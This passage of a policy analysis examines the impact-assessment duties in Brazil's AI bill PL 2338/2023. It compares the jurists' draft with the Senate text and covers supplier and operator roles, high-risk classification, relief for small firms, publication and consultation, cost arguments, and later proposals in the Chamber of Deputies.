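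The jurists' draft also covers some systems that the LGPD and Article 27 of the EU Act leave out. Safety software for a city's water supply, for example, may use no personal data, in which case the LGPD would not require a report. Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure, although other parts of the EU Act require the provider to manage the system's risks. The draft would require an impact assessment of the software and publication of its conclusions.

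## How heavy the duties are and who should carry them

Senators, business groups and civil society organisations have disputed almost every part of the impact assessment, including who should carry it out, which systems should need one and how much the public should see. In its text, the Senate responded to some complaints by narrowing the duties and to others by leaving the decision to regulators.

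### Supplier or operator

The jurists' draft requires both suppliers and operators to carry out the impact assessment. In June 2024 two senators tried to remove this duty from operators. Senator Laércio Oliveira, in *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, proposed assigning it to "suppliers and/or developers". The next day Senator Mecias de Jesus, in *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, proposed the same wording with an almost identical justification.

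The senators argued that operators may lack the technical knowledge to judge a system's risks and cannot see everything the supplier knows, because suppliers often protect the details of their technology as trade secrets. They said that requiring both to assess the system would therefore add bureaucracy and make the system harder to put into use. As a fallback, they suggested that operators could be responsible only for changes they make to a system, but neither amendment's proposed wording included this.

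The senators were right that suppliers know more than operators about how a system works, but suppliers know less about the conditions in which it is used. A supplier may test a tool for reading X-rays on images from modern machines, while a small-town hospital uses it with a machine that is 15 years old. The hospital knows how old its machine is and whether a radiologist checks each result. The fallback would not cover this case, because the hospital has not modified the tool.

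The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) expected that suppliers and operators would probably both need to assess the risks within their control. This view is notable because a law firm and more than 85 companies fund the think tank, and companies would bear much of the cost.

The senators' point about secrecy could equally justify making suppliers share more with operators. The Senate text, which is still before Brazil's National Congress, partly does this. Suppliers must record their governance measures during development so that they can give operators the information operators need for their own governance duties. Each party may also request information from the others for the impact assessment. Trade secrecy limits both provisions, and the article on the assessment sets no procedure for handling a refusal.

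The Senate text renames suppliers "developers" and operators "applicators", and adds a category for distributors. It assigns governance duties according to which phase of the system's life each party controls, so an employer would no longer be responsible for decisions its software vendor made during design. An applicator that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose legally becomes a developer. This rule would probably cover an employer that took a language model supplied for drafting and used it to rank job candidates.

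The Senate did not adopt the exemption for operators, but its wording makes it unclear whether the duty covers operators that only use a system. The duty falls on the developer or applicator that introduces a system or puts it into circulation on the market, taking account of its role in the supply chain. A hospital that buys a finished tool and only uses it arguably does neither. Yet the duty applies whenever the system "or its use" is high-risk, which suggests that the senators meant to include some operators. Regulators or courts would have to decide which reading applies.

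### Which uses should count as high-risk

CIPL objected that the list in Article 17 takes no account of circumstances. One of its examples is a company that uses AI to match staff volunteers to short assignments outside their normal jobs. The list covers allocating tasks to workers, but a poor match here would hardly affect anyone's career. CIPL also distinguished between biometric systems that search for a person among many and those that only confirm a phone user's identity. It added that a fixed list could miss dangerous uses and include harmless ones.

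CIPL proposed that a listed use be presumed high-risk unless the organisation could show that it posed no such risk in its particular context. It wanted a similar rule for the banned uses, but the organisation would need the authority's approval and strong proof that the benefits substantially outweighed the remaining risks.

The effect of a presumption depends on who decides whether a company has rebutted it. A company that decides for itself gains another way to avoid the assessment, while one that has to wait for a regulator may lose more time than the assessment would have taken.

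The Senate text adopts a milder version. A supplier or operator that thinks its system is not high-risk may petition its sector's regulator, with its preliminary assessment attached. The text also exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or do not influence the result. It limits the health entry to aids for diagnosis and medical procedures that pose a significant risk to people, which should exclude software for booking appointments. It no longer names the allocation of tasks, and it excludes biometric systems that only confirm who someone is.

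The Senate also removed the list's separate entry for credit rating, a use that is far from harmless. The consumer institute Idec (2024) had already called its absence from an earlier version a gap. A bank's credit model might therefore escape the impact assessment, unless regulators treated credit as an essential service or added credit rating to the list.

The preliminary assessment became optional for most systems, although suppliers of general-purpose and generative systems must still make one. In December 2024, Senator de Jesus pointed out in another *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023* that this conflicted with a rule requiring suppliers of high-risk systems to send their preliminary assessments to regulators. He proposed making the assessment expressly voluntary and removing it from the documents suppliers must send. A Senado Federal summary of amendments also lists a proposal to delete the preliminary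 assessment altogether. The Senate adopted neither proposal, so the contradiction remains.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) wants the preliminary assessment to be mandatory. It argues that this would not affect innovation at all, because the bill excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. That overstates the case, since a company would still have to do the assessment before launch. But the work need not be heavy, as CIPL itself described it as a simple screening that would spare low-risk systems a full study. A mandatory assessment would also preserve the record that regulators need to check a doubtful classification.

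The Senate text partly makes up for the loss of that record. Regulators may request a preliminary assessment, and an impact assessment is now required whenever the system or its use is high-risk, regardless of what the supplier finds. A company could still overlook this duty, but it could not avoid it simply by giving the system too low a risk rating.

### Small firms

A firm with ten employees needs much the same expertise as a large company to assess the same kind of system, so the assessment costs it a larger share of its income. In its comments on liability, CIPL warned that treating everyone in the supply chain alike would hurt smaller companies and open-source developers. It also said the authority should set clear criteria for impact assessments in advance, because organisations of all sizes would have to meet them.

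The jurists left most of the relief to the authority, which can set separate conditions for small businesses and startups under the closing paragraph of Article 32. Article 24 §3 also lets the authority consider an organisation's economic size when adding requirements to the assessment. This can spare a small firm extra work, but its assessment must still contain the nine items required of everyone. A startup deciding whether to build a high-risk product would not know how much relief to expect until the authority issued its rules.

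Coalizão Direitos na Rede accepts that small and medium-sized organisations could have a lighter preliminary assessment, but it would hold them to the same requirements as everyone else when they put high-risk systems on the market. This is sensible, because a five-person firm can sell a diagnostic tool to hundreds of hospitals. The authority could reduce such a firm's fixed costs without lowering the standard of testing, for instance by publishing the templates that CIPL suggested.

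The Senate text offers more ways to lighten the duties, but they depend mainly on factors other than size. Regulators may simplify the impact assessment according to an organisation's role and the context in which it acts. Simplified rules may also apply to public-interest projects and to open and free standards that are not high-risk. The rules on explanations refer expressly to small companies and startups, and the authority must consider their size when setting deadlines and procedures.

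### Publication and public participation

CIPL doubted that the public database of high-risk systems was feasible or advisable. It feared that the entries could reveal personal data and business information, or help criminals evade fraud detection systems. It also argued that notifying the authority of every proposed high-risk use could burden both government and companies. It added that companies should not lose the legal protection for confidential communications with their lawyers by handing over an assessment.

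The draft already meets part of this objection by limiting publication to conclusions and protecting trade secrets. The fraud example is harder to answer, because a weakness that criminals could exploit is not necessarily a trade secret. Notification might give an authority with few staff more files than it could read, but without notification the authority would depend largely on complaints.

CIPL responded to the requirement for public participation in every update by saying that experts should conduct the assessments. The two are compatible, since experts can do the analysis and still ask patients or job applicants about problems their tests might miss. Frequent consultations would take time, though, and a supplier that retrained its model every month would need the simplified procedure that the draft allows.

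Data Privacy Brasil (2025) asks for more procedure, and its proposals cover the steps of the impact assessment, among other subjects. This might also benefit companies, because a supplier that knows whom to consult and what to publish can plan the work instead of guessing what a regulator will accept under a vague duty.

The Senate made the timing of the assessment firmer but weakened participation and publicity:

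| | Jurists' draft | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Suppliers and operators | The supplier or operator that puts the system on the market, according to its role |
| First assessment | Before launch by implication | Expressly before launch |
| Updates | At intervals set by the authority | At intervals set by regulators, and at least after significant changes |
| Public participation | Required for every update; required for the first assessment if the authority so decides | Required only where regulators so decide |
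| What is public | Conclusions, including the purpose, mitigation measures, residual risk and any participation by affected groups | Conclusions, with no minimum content in the article itself |
| Unexpected risks after launch | Immediate notice to the authority and the people affected | Immediate notice of relevant risks to the regulator and others in the supply chain; notice to affected people when necessary |
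| Data protection report | No rule on combining the documents | Organisations may prepare the two together |

The changes to timing are clear improvements, because they settle whether the first assessment must come before launch and tie updates to significant changes as well as to a regular schedule. Combining the assessment with the data protection report would also spare organisations duplicate work.

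The public would lose more. A company could publish conclusions that did not mention the residual risk, unless later regulations restored the minimum content. The Senate's list of measures for public bodies no longer includes a consultation before they use a high-risk system, and it requires them to publish preliminary assessments only for high-risk systems. The right to an explanation is now subject to trade secrecy, and a "reasonable" period replaces the 15-day deadline. These changes make compliance easier for companies but work against the jurists' aim of letting outsiders scrutinise the risks.

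### Innovation and the evidence on cost

Brazil's federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União, reviewed the AI bills in Congress and warned that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation. It favoured flexible rules that lawmakers could revise as the technology changed, according to *Parecer* by the Senate committee's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes (2024). The lawyers' institute IAB described the July 2024 version as a model of "extreme complexity".

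Data Privacy Brasil shares the jurists' view that the law can both protect people and encourage innovation. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, offers some support for this view. It writes that the lack of a specific AI law creates legal uncertainty, and it calls for clear rules that promote innovation without compromising safety or fundamental rights.

That supports having a law, but not necessarily the jurists' draft, which leaves so much to later rules that companies would gain less certainty from it than the jurists hoped. The audit court's approach has a similar drawback, because companies find it hard to plan around rules that change often.

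The duties could be expensive even if rights and innovation are compatible. CIPL warned that presuming fault when lower-risk systems cause damage could significantly raise the cost of simple AI tools. But its comment on notifying the authority doesn't estimate the work involved, and the June 2024 amendments criticise bureaucracy without quantifying it. The costs are plausible, but these objections don't show how large they would be.

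Any estimate of the work required by the jurists' draft would depend heavily on decisions that the authority has yet to make, and would be of little use unless it stated its assumptions about them. Suppose, for illustration, that a first assessment takes 200 hours and each update takes 50. Over three years, one update a year would bring the total to 350 hours, while four a year would bring it to 800. If the supplier and the operator each had to do the same amount of work, the totals would double to 700 and 1,600 hours. Outside auditors and public consultations would add more.

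Brazil's courts already have some experience with related duties. In 2020 the National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of the courts, issued a resolution on their use of AI. Gomes reports that the resolution required data to come from secure sources and AI models to be checked for prejudice. Their experience is of little help in judging the burden on a startup, however, because courts do not have to recover the cost of compliance from customers or protect a product from competitors.

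### Proposals in the Chamber

At a Chamber of Deputies hearing in July 2025, André Batista of Insper, a business school in São Paulo, proposed changing Article 26 of the Senate text, which covers when impact assessments are done and updated. In slides published by the Chamber, he also proposed giving end users information about a system's purpose, recommended conditions of use, limitations and known adverse effects, like the leaflet in a box of medicine. He argued that this would provide transparency without bureaucracy and reduce companies' legal risk. Such a leaflet could help a hospital use a diagnostic tool properly, but it could not replace an assessment of how the tool performs on that hospital's own patients.

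The Chamber has not yet settled on its own version of these duties. Its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report in June 2026, according to Lins. By October the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to the bill (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

Companies could also face some similar duties under a separate consumer bill. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that the Committee on Science, Technology and Innovation approved the bill in June. It would require transparency, human review of automated decisions and audits to combat algorithmic discrimination. If Congress passed both bills without coordinating them, a company might have to examine the same system for bias under two sets of rules.
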